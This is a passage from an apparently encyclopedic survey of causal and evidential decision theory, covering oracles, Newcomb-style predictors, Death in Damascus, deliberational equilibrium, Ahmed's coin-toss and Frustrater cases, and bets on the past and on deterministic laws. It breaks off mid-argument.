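Hieronymi uses an example to answer the objection that people are certain of their choices only once they have made them. A woman's best friend confidently predicts that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes the prediction, but she hasn't decided yet, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to suspend her belief in the prediction. If anything, she becomes more convinced that her friend knows her well.

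Hieronymi thinks that people who find this impossible are confusing an outcome that is certain with one that is *impervious* to their efforts, meaning that no decision of theirs will affect it. An outcome can be either one without the other:

| | Impervious to her decisions | Depends on her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | She will die someday | She will marry the partner she loves |
| Uncertain | A genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal | She may accept a job she has doubts about |

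If your decisions can't affect an outcome, it makes sense to accept the outcome and plan around it. Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude. It would be a mistake for a woman who is sure that she will marry her partner to take this attitude, because the wedding won't happen unless she decides to go through with it.

The same mistake could cost someone $99. A woman told that she will take the $1 might say there was nothing she could do. Gallow replies that an act can be known without being inevitable, and compares her to someone who stays in bed on the morning of an important meeting because he knows he will miss it. He knows this only because he knows he won't get up, and if he got up he would no longer know it. Similarly, as the woman reaches for the $100, she should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard it.

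A forecast that you will make a bad decision may still be worth acting on. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but knows that he will put it off. He could bet that he will finish it, or turn the review down. Oedipus has no similar way to avoid what was prophesied, so perhaps the best he can do is resist it.

But people can also use a forecast as an excuse. Hieronymi takes an example from Stephen White, in which Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. In one version, he tells a friend's secret now, to impress a popular crowd, because he would have told it sooner or later anyway. In another, he tells it now because telling it later would do much more damage. He makes the same prediction about himself in both versions, but he uses it to protect his friend only in the second.

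### Did Billy have a good reason to take one box?

In Rennick's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a game-show contestant named Billy seems to act on a forecast alone. The game works like Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor can see the future. Billy has told all his friends that he will take both boxes, and he even dreams about it. Then the predictor tells him that he will take one box, and he takes one because he now knows that he will.

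Joyce calls this reasoning a fallacy. It would have supported taking both boxes just as well if the predictor had said "both". But Billy had a better reason to take one box. The predictor sees his choice, so the choice helps cause both the earlier prediction and the contents of the opaque box. CDT can therefore recommend one box too. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne note, Joyce would not count this as a Newcomb problem, because the agent in a Newcomb problem must believe that her act doesn't affect the prediction.

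Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that a causal decision theorist could still try to take both boxes in such a game. If the million is there, some accident will stop him from taking the second box, but he won't have given up $1,000 on purpose. This is a weak reason for Billy to try, because he can expect to succeed and then find the opaque box empty.

### Tips about a coin

An oracle may also forecast something that the agent doesn't control. Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that such forecasts reveal a tension in David Lewis's views. Lewis held that people should normally be as confident of an event as its known chance warrants, so they should be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. He made an exception for someone with a crystal ball, who may trust what she sees in it. But as a defender of CDT, he also held that a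 mere correlation between an act and an outcome should not affect a choice.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne set out two of Price's cases. In the one he calls Chewcomb, God offers a woman a free bet on a fair coin. She wins £100 if she bets on heads and is right, and £50 if she bets on tails and is right. Satan, who can see the future, then tells her that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when she bets. The expected winnings are:

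| | Using the 50% chance | Using Satan's tip |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | £50 | £1 |
| Bet on tails | £25 | £49.50 |

Price thinks she should obviously bet on tails. In his other case, she can take an opaque box, either alone or with a transparent box holding £1,000. The opaque box will contain £1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan tells her the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If she uses this tip as EDT recommends, she should expect £990,000 from taking one box and £11,000 from taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because her choice doesn't affect the coin. Price argues that someone who follows Satan's tip in Chewcomb should follow it here too.

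He proposes to remove the conflict by redefining causation, so that an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert evidential decision maker would treat the act as changing the outcome's probability. Under this definition, taking one box makes tails more likely, and CDT and EDT agree.

Lewis may not need this remedy, because the two tips differ. In Chewcomb, the woman will be betting whether she picks heads or tails, so she should be 99% confident of tails either way, and CDT recommends betting on tails. In the other case, her confidence in tails depends on which option she expects to take, but taking both boxes is worth £1,000 more however confident she is. She can therefore consistently follow the first tip and take both boxes after the second.

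Gallow supports this way of applying CDT. When an agent imagines acting differently, she should hold fixed everything that her act doesn't influence, including how a coin will land. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle says that it will land tails. If the agent still used the 50% chance, she would value the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and accept it. If she holds tails fixed, she expects to lose $50 and refuses.

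Gallow also gives a simpler, two-box version of the puzzle. A girl and her sister each have a Christmas present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle tells the girl that the present she will put a sticker on contains the toy. Under EDT, she should put it on her own present. The same is true under a theory by Christopher Hitchcock that departs from ordinary CDT in such cases. But the sticker can't move the toy. Gallow imagines one of the sisters paying $90 to put the sticker on her own present while an observer who can see inside both presents looks on. She gets nothing for the $90, whether the observer sees a toy or coal in her present.

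### Should a time traveller cut off his thumb?

Nikk Effingham argues that time travel can make CDT agree with EDT. In an example that Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, a man travels back to an archaeological dig where people can keep whatever they find. He wants a certain statue. A newspaper from the next day, which is probably accurate, reports that someone with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and the man has a pair of hedge clippers. He values the statue more than a thumb, and Effingham thinks he should cut off one of his thumbs.

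Effingham argues that nobody should bet on a time traveller like Lewis's Tim killing his own grandfather, even at odds of ten million to one, because we should expect a very unlikely accident sooner than something impossible. Effingham then applies the same principle to other choices. If the newspaper is right, nobody with two thumbs can have found the statue, so whether the man finds it depends on whether he loses a thumb.

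Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this shows only that he won't find the statue if he keeps both thumbs. He could cut one off and still not find it, because another digger could lose a thumb and find it instead. If we add that everyone else will keep both thumbs, the newspaper implies that he will find the statue and somehow lose a thumb. He can be glad about the statue, regret the thumb, and carry on digging.

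### Irrational, or only absurd?

Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that causal decision theorists can keep their usual advice when they have information from the future. Following it may lose them money, which makes them look absurd but not irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare such a person to someone who isn't superstitious and walks under a ladder, then trips and drops her keys down a drain. She looks ridiculous when her superstitious friend says "You see?", but she made no mistake. In Newcomb's problem both sides can look ridiculous, since one-boxers leave $1,000 behind and two-boxers usually miss the million.

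They would even defend someone who bets on heads in Chewcomb, because heads offers an equal chance of a larger prize. If he wins nothing, he can reply, as Lewis did about the million in Newcomb's problem, that the prize was reserved for the irrational.

They are right that losing money doesn't prove that a choice was irrational. But the woman who walked under the ladder had no reason to expect a fall, while the man who bets on heads has excellent evidence that he will lose. If his choice is wrong only in looking absurd, it is hard to see what evidence could ever count against a bet. CDT can recommend tails in Chewcomb, so it doesn't need this defence there, but it needs something like it when the coin decides what is in the opaque box, because most people who take both boxes will leave with only £1,000.

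### What exactly did the oracle say?

"You have been told the future" can mean that you know what you will do, or what will happen to you. Either way, you don't learn how reliable the oracle is about people who resist it. An example that Lewis discussed in letters to Rabinowicz in 1982 shows why the two meanings need to be distinguished. A poor soldier is about to go into battle and could spend her life savings on armour. An oracle tells her she will survive, but not whether she will have bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether it would be rational to buy it. Effingham thinks she should save her money.

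Gallow assigns numbers to the case. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. Surviving is worth 10 to her and keeping her savings is worth 1. If she hears nothing from the oracle, buying the armour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and refusing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. The table shows how different information changes these values.

| What she learns | Buying | Refusing |
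|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 2 |
| She will refuse | 9 | 2 |
| She will survive, according to EDT | 10 | 11 |
| She will survive, according to CDT, if she expects to buy | 10 | 2 |
| She will survive, according to CDT, if she expects to refuse | 9 | 11 |

If the oracle says only that she will refuse the armour, the prediction doesn't change her chances of surviving with it or without it, so she should buy it and prove the oracle wrong. A prediction of her act would matter if it also revealed something about the payoffs, as a full glass box does in the transparent Newcomb problem.

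**What will happen.** If the oracle says that she will survive, EDT tells her to refuse, since she will be alive either way and might as well keep her savings. CDT's answer depends on why the forecast is true. If she is going to buy the armour, the oracle may have foreseen her surviving because of it, and without it she would be back to a 10% chance. If she is going to refuse, the oracle foresaw her surviving without armour, so she doesn't need any. Let c be her confidence that she will buy it:

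- Buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
- Refusing: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 0.2. So "you will survive" does not mean "you will survive whatever you do". Gallow finds the same confusion in an example by Reuben Stern, in which an oracle tells someone that her lungs will blacken, which leads to cancer. Stern says she may as well enjoy smoking. But if almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs, smoking is how she would make the forecast come true.

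**The oracle may be less reliable if the soldier resists.** Suppose the oracle tells her, "You will buy the armour and survive." It has said the same thing to 10,000 other soldiers. Of these, 9,900 bought armour and survived. The other 100 refused, and only 10 of them survived. The oracle was right about survival 99.1% of the time, but only 10% of the time for those who refused. By this record, refusing is worth 2 and buying is worth 10.

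If all 100 had survived, the oracle's overall record would have risen only from 99.1% to 100%, but refusing would be worth 11, and EDT would recommend it. CDT would still favour buying as long as she was sure she would buy, but would favour refusing if she came to expect to refuse. An impressive overall record may come almost entirely from people who did as the oracle said, so it may be very weak evidence about what happens to those who don't.

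The soldier's response to each forecast also limits what the oracle can truthfully tell her. The online post *the principle of satisfying foreknowledge* argues that someone who follows CDT can foresee only a future that she would not expect to improve by acting differently. If the soldier follows CDT, an oracle that says only "you will refuse" will be wrong, because she will buy the armour. But "you will buy the armour and survive" and "you will refuse it and survive" could both be self-consistent. She would rather hear the second, because she would keep her savings, but she can't choose which one the oracle announces.

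## What should you choose when each option is evidence that the other is better?

An agent who can't see a reliable predictor's forecast of her choice may still get evidence about it by noticing which option she is about to choose. In Newcomb's problem, this evidence doesn't change what CDT recommends, which is to take both boxes even if she is sure that the opaque one is empty. But suppose the predictor has made the option it forecast worse than the other. As soon as she expects to choose one option, CDT will recommend the other.

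Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example in 1978, moving the story of the appointment in Samarra to Damascus and Aleppo. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, and the man must decide whether to stay or flee to Aleppo. Death keeps an appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using very reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book lists the city he will be in on the day.

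### Leaning towards one city favours the other

Suppose a woman in this position values surviving at 1,000 and dying at 0, and travelling to Aleppo costs her 1. Whichever city she ends up in, there is a 90% chance that Death's book names it. EDT uses this figure directly:

- Damascus: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- Aleppo: 0.1 × 1,000 − 1 = 99

EDT therefore tells her to stay in Damascus and save the fare.

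Under CDT, she holds the entry in the book fixed, since nothing she does now can change it. But she doesn't know what it says, and her opinion about it depends on what she expects to do. If a is her confidence that she will go to Aleppo, the probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. The causal values are then:

- Damascus: 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.8a) = 100 + 800a
- Aleppo: 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8a) − 1 = 899 − 800a

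| Her confidence that she will go to Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 899 | Aleppo |
| 10% | 180 | 819 | Aleppo |
| 40% | 420 | 579 | Aleppo |
| 49.9375% | 499.5 | 499.5 | neither |
| 70% | 660 | 339 | Damascus |
| 100% | 900 | 99 | Damascus |

CDT's advice switches from Aleppo to Damascus as a rises past 0.499375. At exactly that value, CDT permits either city, so the woman can be 49.9375% confident of going to Aleppo without conflicting with CDT's advice. This differs from the poll with a jump at 50%, which had no correct forecast.

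She faces this conflict whenever she is certain which city she will go to. Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility assuming the agent chooses it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither city is. Schwarz thinks that defenders of CDT should treat only ratifiable acts as permissible and that an agent with no ratifiable act should remain undecided.

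### Where does deliberation stop?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent's calculations keep giving her new evidence. Suppose the woman starts 10% confident that she will go to Aleppo. She works out that Aleppo is much better, and because she considers herself rational, she becomes more confident that she will go there. This makes it more likely that Death's book names Aleppo, so she has to recalculate.

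Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that if the agent adjusts her confidence continuously, it moves steadily to the point where the two cities are equally good. If she adjusts it in separate steps, she may overshoot and swing back and forth, but she will still settle there if the steps shrink suitably. At that point, called a deliberational equilibrium, her calculations give her no reason to change her mind.

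Philosophers disagree about whether she has to reach the equilibrium before she acts. James Joyce holds that a rational agent uses all the relevant information she can get without giving anything up. Her own inclinations are evidence of where Death will be, and she ignores that evidence if she acts on her first calculation. Frank Arntzenius goes further and says an ideally rational person would be at the equilibrium from the start. On his view, the step-by-step process only helps us see that the equilibrium exists.

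Armendt thinks neither requirement is part of CDT. The theory evaluates options using the agent's current beliefs, so if the woman has to stop deliberating when she is 10% confident of going to Aleppo, she should go to Aleppo. Thinking takes time, and a person with a day to escape might reasonably stop early. Armendt adds that all three views support the same practical advice, which is that someone who recognises this kind of problem can skip the calculations and "just pick".

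It is less clear what picking amounts to. Her 49.9375% confidence that she will go to Aleppo is a prediction, and it doesn't settle which city she should choose. Joyce says she may choose either. Arntzenius treats her state of belief as a mixed act, one that takes her to Aleppo with that probability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal relies on an incorrect method of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

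By the woman's own estimates, she is 90% likely to die, because Death's book is 90% likely to name whichever city she picks. Yet at the equilibrium, CDT values each city at 499.5, as if she had about an even chance of surviving there. Both calculations are correct, but only the first takes account of the correlation between her choice and the book.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares make this look worse by supposing that Death is never wrong. The equilibrium probability of going to Aleppo is then 49.95%, so just under half of CDT's followers pay for the trip and die there. They would have died in Damascus too, but without paying the fare. Levinstein and Soares agree with EDT that the woman should stay, though they support functional decision theory, under which she considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output.

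They reject EDT because of a case they call XOR Blackmail. A woman has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. If she gets the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house is fine, so under EDT she should pay. But people who would pay don't get the letter when they have termites, and they have termites just as often as people who wouldn't pay.

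### Decisions that support or undermine themselves

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) examines theories, including CDT, under which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. A decision is self-frustrating if expecting to make it counts against it, as in Damascus, and self-reinforcing if expecting to make it counts in its favour.

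Skyrms described a problem that contains both kinds. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, J, K and L, depending on which one it expects the agent to choose:

| | Forecast: J | Forecast: K | Forecast: L |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| She chooses K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She chooses L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Choosing J is self-reinforcing, because if she is sure she will choose it, the other two shells are empty. Choosing K or L is self-undermining, because whichever of them she expects to choose, the other holds a dollar more. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and she thinks K and L equally likely. If she starts out more than about 90.5% confident that she will choose J, deliberation makes her more confident, and she gets $1. If she starts out less confident, she ends up undecided between K and L and gets $9. CDT can therefore give different advice to two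 people with the same tastes and the same information about the predictor, only because they began with different expectations about what they would choose.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use this case to argue against the rule that one should always choose a ratifiable option if there is one. J is the only ratifiable shell, so following the rule means choosing $1 over an almost certain $9. They conclude that being ratifiable does not in itself make an option better.

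Deliberation can also end close to one option without ruling out the other. In Andy Egan's best-known example, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them but would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) values pressing at 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and values refraining at 0. Paul is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't.

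If Paul begins with a 5% probability that he is a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 and recommends it. As he becomes more inclined to press, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath. He reaches equilibrium when he is about 95% confident that he won't press. CDT then rates pressing and refraining equally, so if he may pick either, he may still press. EDT, by contrast, values pressing at −890.

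Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press. Armendt replies to a similar example of Egan's, in which Mary considers shooting a rival but knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Armendt argues that the feeling that she shouldn't shoot comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. If she takes another step and decides not to shoot, she has evidence that she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again. CDT's first recommendation was right for the beliefs she had then, and the recommendation changes when her beliefs change.

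This reply shows that CDT never tells people to do what they currently expect to turn out worse. But Egan can still object that CDT allows Paul to press at the equilibrium. Joyce suspects that people's reactions to such examples reflect how the examples are framed and people's aversion to losses. That may be part of the explanation, since Paul has far more to regret if he presses and dies than if he refrains and misses a benefit. *Intentions and instability* also defends CDT, arguing that Egan's objection fails if the options people choose between are intentions.

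### Would you pay for a coin that Death can't predict?

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed gives the traveller a third option. She can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where she goes, and Death can't predict the toss. She has a 10% chance of surviving if she picks a city herself and a 50% chance if she uses the coin.

Suppose heads sends her to Aleppo and tails keeps her in Damascus. Since she pays the fare half the time, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 = 499.5 under EDT, less the fee. Her other options are worth 100 and 99, so according to EDT she should be willing to pay up to 399.5 for the toss.

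CDT also values the coin at 499.5 less the fee, but never recommends buying it. Whatever she believes about Death's book, a free toss is worth exactly the average of the two cities. The average can't be higher than both, so at least one city is always as good as a free toss and better than a paid one. At the equilibrium, both cities are worth 499.5, so even a fee of a penny would be too much. Ahmed takes this to be a decisive objection to CDT.

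#### What exactly can Death predict?

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, argues that the case is incomplete until someone explains how Death predicts people so well but can't predict a coin. For example, if Death reads brains, he might miss a later random event in a coin, but he might also miss a random event in the brain that decides an undecided person's choice. Lu thinks that once we consider particular explanations, it is no longer obvious that the agent should toss the coin.

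Schwarz (2017), in a post also called *Dicing with death*, compares four possibilities. If the woman is still undecided when deliberation ends, something has to break the tie, and Death may or may not be able to predict the result. The table shows the average results if survival is worth 1,000, both cities cost nothing to reach, and Death is never wrong about anything he can predict.

| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT, who stays undecided | Follower of EDT |
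|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 500 | 500 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 500 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 500 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. In the first two rows, CDT's followers do better because their indecision works like a free coin. The comparison slightly favors CDT, because a follower of EDT who knew that Death couldn't predict the tie-break would also have a good reason to stay undecided, if she could do so on purpose.

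Schwarz also doubts that CDT recommends indecision in the third row. An undecided woman there knows that Death has foreseen how the tie will break, so she expects to die. But each city, considered separately, seems to offer an even chance of survival, so either seems better than staying undecided. If she starts to lean towards one, the other looks better. If she becomes sure she will toss the coin, going straight to a city looks better because it saves the fee. CDT then recommends against every state she could be in.

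Schwarz is unsure whether decision theory has no advice to give here or needs a further rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule would rank states by how well the agent can expect to do in each. Deciding to toss the coin would rank highest, so adding the rule to CDT would give the answer Ahmed wants.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition that she should toss. Suppose the woman would lose both her arms if she tossed the coin. If she is confident that she will toss it, she has no particular reason to think Death is waiting in Aleppo, so she could walk there with her arms intact and have the same chance of surviving. People may favour the coin because they assume one option must be rational, and going to either city clearly isn't.

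Solomon defends indifference between a free toss and the two cities. The toss cuts the woman's chance of dying from 100% to 50% if Death is waiting where she would otherwise go, and raises it from 0% to 50% if he isn't. Solomon treats these two cases as equally likely, so the toss is as likely to hurt her as to help her. But they are equally likely only if she ignores the evidence her choice gives about where Death is. If she goes to Aleppo, he is 90% likely to be there. A causalist can refuse to count this evidence, but then Solomon's argument gives Ahmed no new reason to do the same.

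Other versions change what happens to people who randomise. Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can predict any mental coin the woman tosses, because otherwise he wouldn't be a nearly perfect predictor, so a coin that seems random to her doesn't help her. Paul Weirich imagines a Death who knows when someone is randomising, drops his appointments and hunts that person down wherever she is. Tossing a coin would then hurt her chances. So knowing that Death predicts her with 90% accuracy isn't enough to decide what she should do. We also need to know whether that accuracy covers her coin and her tie-breaking, and whether Death punishes her for using either.

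### The envelope that CDT never takes

Spencer and Wells describe a predictor called the Frustrater, who gives the agent a choice between two opaque boxes and an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, and the Frustrater has distributed the money according to its forecast:

| | Forecast: box A | Forecast: box B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
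| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and its errors are evenly divided, someone who takes a box gets 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 on average. Spencer and Wells think she is rationally required to take the envelope, and EDT also recommends it. CDT never recommends the envelope because, whatever she believes about the forecast, the causal values of the two boxes total $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more.

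Deliberating longer doesn't help. If she leans towards box A, box B looks better, and vice versa. If she leans towards the envelope, each box seems likely to contain $50. So she becomes less and less inclined to take the envelope, until she is sure she won't take it and is undecided between the boxes.

Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but it isn't always the same highway that is faster. If she expects other commuters to think as she does, choosing a highway gives her evidence that it will be the slow one. The ferry then seems the sensible choice, although one of the highways is certain to be faster.

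The verdict again depends on whether the agent can randomise. If she could choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the Frustrater couldn't predict, she would expect to get $50 whatever the forecast, because the boxes always contain $100 in total. Tossing the coin would then be better than taking the envelope. Spencer and Wells therefore assume either that she can't randomise or that the Frustrater can tell when she does and punishes her severely.

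#### Is it just caution?

Solomon argues that people like the envelope because it is safe. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility allows for this. It starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater forecast the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, either box is worth

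$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25

which is less than $40. With this attitude to risk and a 90% accurate Frustrater, she reaches an equilibrium at which she is about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Causalists who think this kind of caution is irrational can say that the appeal of the envelope is irrational too.

Caution doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose a fair coin had determined which box got the $100. Someone who doesn't mind risk would then take a box, since it is worth $50 on average. With the Frustrater, the same person would seem to have a good reason to take the envelope, because nine out of ten people who take a box find it empty. Solomon answers that causalists already refuse to use this kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem, so they can't use it here. His version of CDT allows a cautious person to take the envelope but doesn't require everyone to.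 It also makes no difference in the case of Ahmed's coin, because the coin has the same worst outcome as the two cities.

Followers of CDT may even give up money to avoid the Frustrater. In a later example of Spencer's, an agent can enter one room and get $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. A follower of CDT who isn't cautious knows that she would take a box in the second room. Before she enters, she treats that choice like any other future event and uses it as evidence of what the box contains, so she expects to get only about $7.50. She takes the $35, although she could have had $40 from the envelope. Solomon's cautious agent avoids this loss if she expects to take the envelope.

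Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* removes the safe option. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and the agent can take either box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already revealed which box she will end up taking. An agent who follows CDT turns down the $1,000 because she treats a choice made now as independent of where the million is, but treats her later choice as one the scan has probably predicted. She ends up $1,000 poorer and gains nothing by choosing sooner.

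#### Can you take the envelope and still take both boxes?

Spencer and Wells take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they need a reason to treat the Frustrater differently. They argue that a value can guide an agent only if she can know both which option she will choose and that it maximises that value. In Newcomb's problem, she can know that she will take both boxes and that this has the highest causal expected value. With the Frustrater, as soon as she knows what she will choose, she knows that another option has a higher causal expected value.

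They give a second reason using another predictor, the Semi-Frustrater. An agent can press a white or a black button with either hand. Each button gives her the contents of a different box, and the predictor has put $100 in the box it predicts she won't choose. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Using her right hand is worth 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and using her left is worth $50.

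Whichever button she presses, she would get $5 more by pressing it with her right hand, so CDT always recommends using the right. Spencer and Wells say she should use her left. The predictor can't foresee which button she will press with her left hand, so using it is like paying $5 to toss a coin. People who use their right hand can't reply, as two-boxers do, that the richer group had more money available, because every room contains exactly $105. Spencer and Wells conclude that people who use their left hand are richer only because they choose better.

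Average winnings can also count against EDT, as they did when the boxes were transparent. *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* adds a game against a demon in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT.

Spencer himself has since made the combined position harder to defend. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, he and Borchert construct a hybrid of the two problems to show how difficult it is to justify taking the envelope in one and both boxes in the other. A causalist who takes the envelope because most people who choose a box leave with nothing will have trouble explaining why it doesn't matter that most two-boxers end up poor.

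## Can causal reasoning guide choice if the prediction follows from the past and the laws?

CDT compares acts by holding fixed everything they don't affect. Suppose a deterministic predictor worked out yesterday, from the exact state of the world and the laws of nature, that a woman would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She can't affect yesterday's state or the laws. But together they imply that she takes both boxes, so she can't hold the state and the laws fixed while she imagines taking only one box. As Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, facts outside a person's control can together imply a fact that seemed to be within their control.

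### What would have been different?

People usually imagine a different act without asking whether the past and the laws allow it. *Causal decision theories* uses the example of Lee Harvey Oswald. We keep everything the same until he decides to shoot Kennedy, change only the decision, and work out what would have happened. But if the laws are deterministic, the same past can't lead to a different decision, so we must also imagine a different past or different laws.

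David Lewis held that if the woman had taken one box, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice. Then a "small miracle" would have occurred, such as a neuron firing in violation of the actual laws. The predictor would already have forecast that she would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. Its forecast would have been false even though it had calculated correctly. CDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes.

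Lewis's account has odd consequences elsewhere. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* quotes an example by Cian Dorr about Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. His opponent Nancy thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Nancy would have been right.

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ instead. If the woman had taken one box, particles would have been in slightly different places all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Normally nobody would notice, but this predictor bases its forecast on the exact positions of particles. If it had still calculated correctly, it would have forecast one box and put the million in. Otherwise, one of the microscopic differences would have made it miscalculate. So if the laws and the predictor's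 design rule out any error, a version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals recommends taking one box.

One could also hold both the past and the laws fixed and conclude that nothing would have been different, but then every option would have the same value, and CDT could never recommend one over another.

### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed presents the difficulty as a bet. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she must either raise or lower her hand. Each act is a bet on the proposition P, which states that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

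| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects what the world was like 10 million years ago, so CDT holds P fixed. If p is her confidence in P, the two acts are worth:

- Raising: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Lowering: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is better by $9 whatever p is. But if she raises it, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She could win or lose $10 only if the laws of nature failed. She knows all this in advance, and a bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she followed CDT's advice.

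The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that can't be wrong. Ahmed thinks Suzie's case is worse for CDT, partly because many people would still take both boxes in that version of Newcomb's problem, while everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", thought she should lower her hand. Plenty of sensible people also believe in determinism, whereas only an eccentric person would believe in an infallible predictor.

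Schwarz suspects that the wording partly shapes how we judge the case. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he argues that it is easy to read P as little more than the claim that Suzie will lower her hand and that this isn't due to chance. She can control whether that claim is true. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, her winnings depend only on what she does with it, so CDT agrees that she should lower it.

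Schwarz prefers a version without a bookmaker. In it, a woman strongly wants the world to have been in one of the states that would lead her to lower her hand, but she also enjoys raising it. She can't do anything about the past, so Schwarz is inclined to think she should raise her hand, just as a two-boxer takes the extra $1,000. Under Dorr's counterfactuals she should lower it, because the past would then have been as she wanted. Schwarz objects that her lowering her hand would not be why the past was that way, so nothing good would have resulted from her act.

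His version does make it look more reasonable for Suzie to raise her hand. But if a scientist settles the bet by examining traces of the ancient world and never looks at her hand, she still knows that she will lose a dollar if she raises it, so the wording can't be the whole problem.

### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* pairs this case with another. A woman has excellent evidence for a deterministic theory of the laws, L. She has to affirm or deny L, and all she wants is to say something true, so she should obviously affirm it.

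Under Lewis's counterfactuals, CDT instead recommends denying L. Suppose L is true and she affirms it. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial true. So whenever she would speak truly by affirming L, she would also speak truly by denying it. Denial can't do worse, and it does better if there is any chance that L would be false whatever she did. Schwarz imagines her explaining to a colleague that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she hadn't denied it. He considers this case the real challenge to CDT.

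Dorr's counterfactuals give the right answer here, because they hold the laws fixed whatever she does. But Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a bet for which they give the wrong answer. It has Suzie's payoffs, but the proposition is now that the laws and the universe's *actual* state at noon yesterday together determine that she won't raise her arm. Since the proposition specifies the actual state, its truth depends only on the laws. Under Dorr's counterfactuals, its truth therefore doesn't vary with her act, so CDT again recommends the bet that is sure to lose.

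Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the trouble doesn't come from any particular theory of counterfactuals. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in L. Let H be a claim about the state of the world in 1900 that, together with L, implies that she will now raise her hand. She tries to keep her confidence in L and her confidence in H the same, whichever act she imagines:

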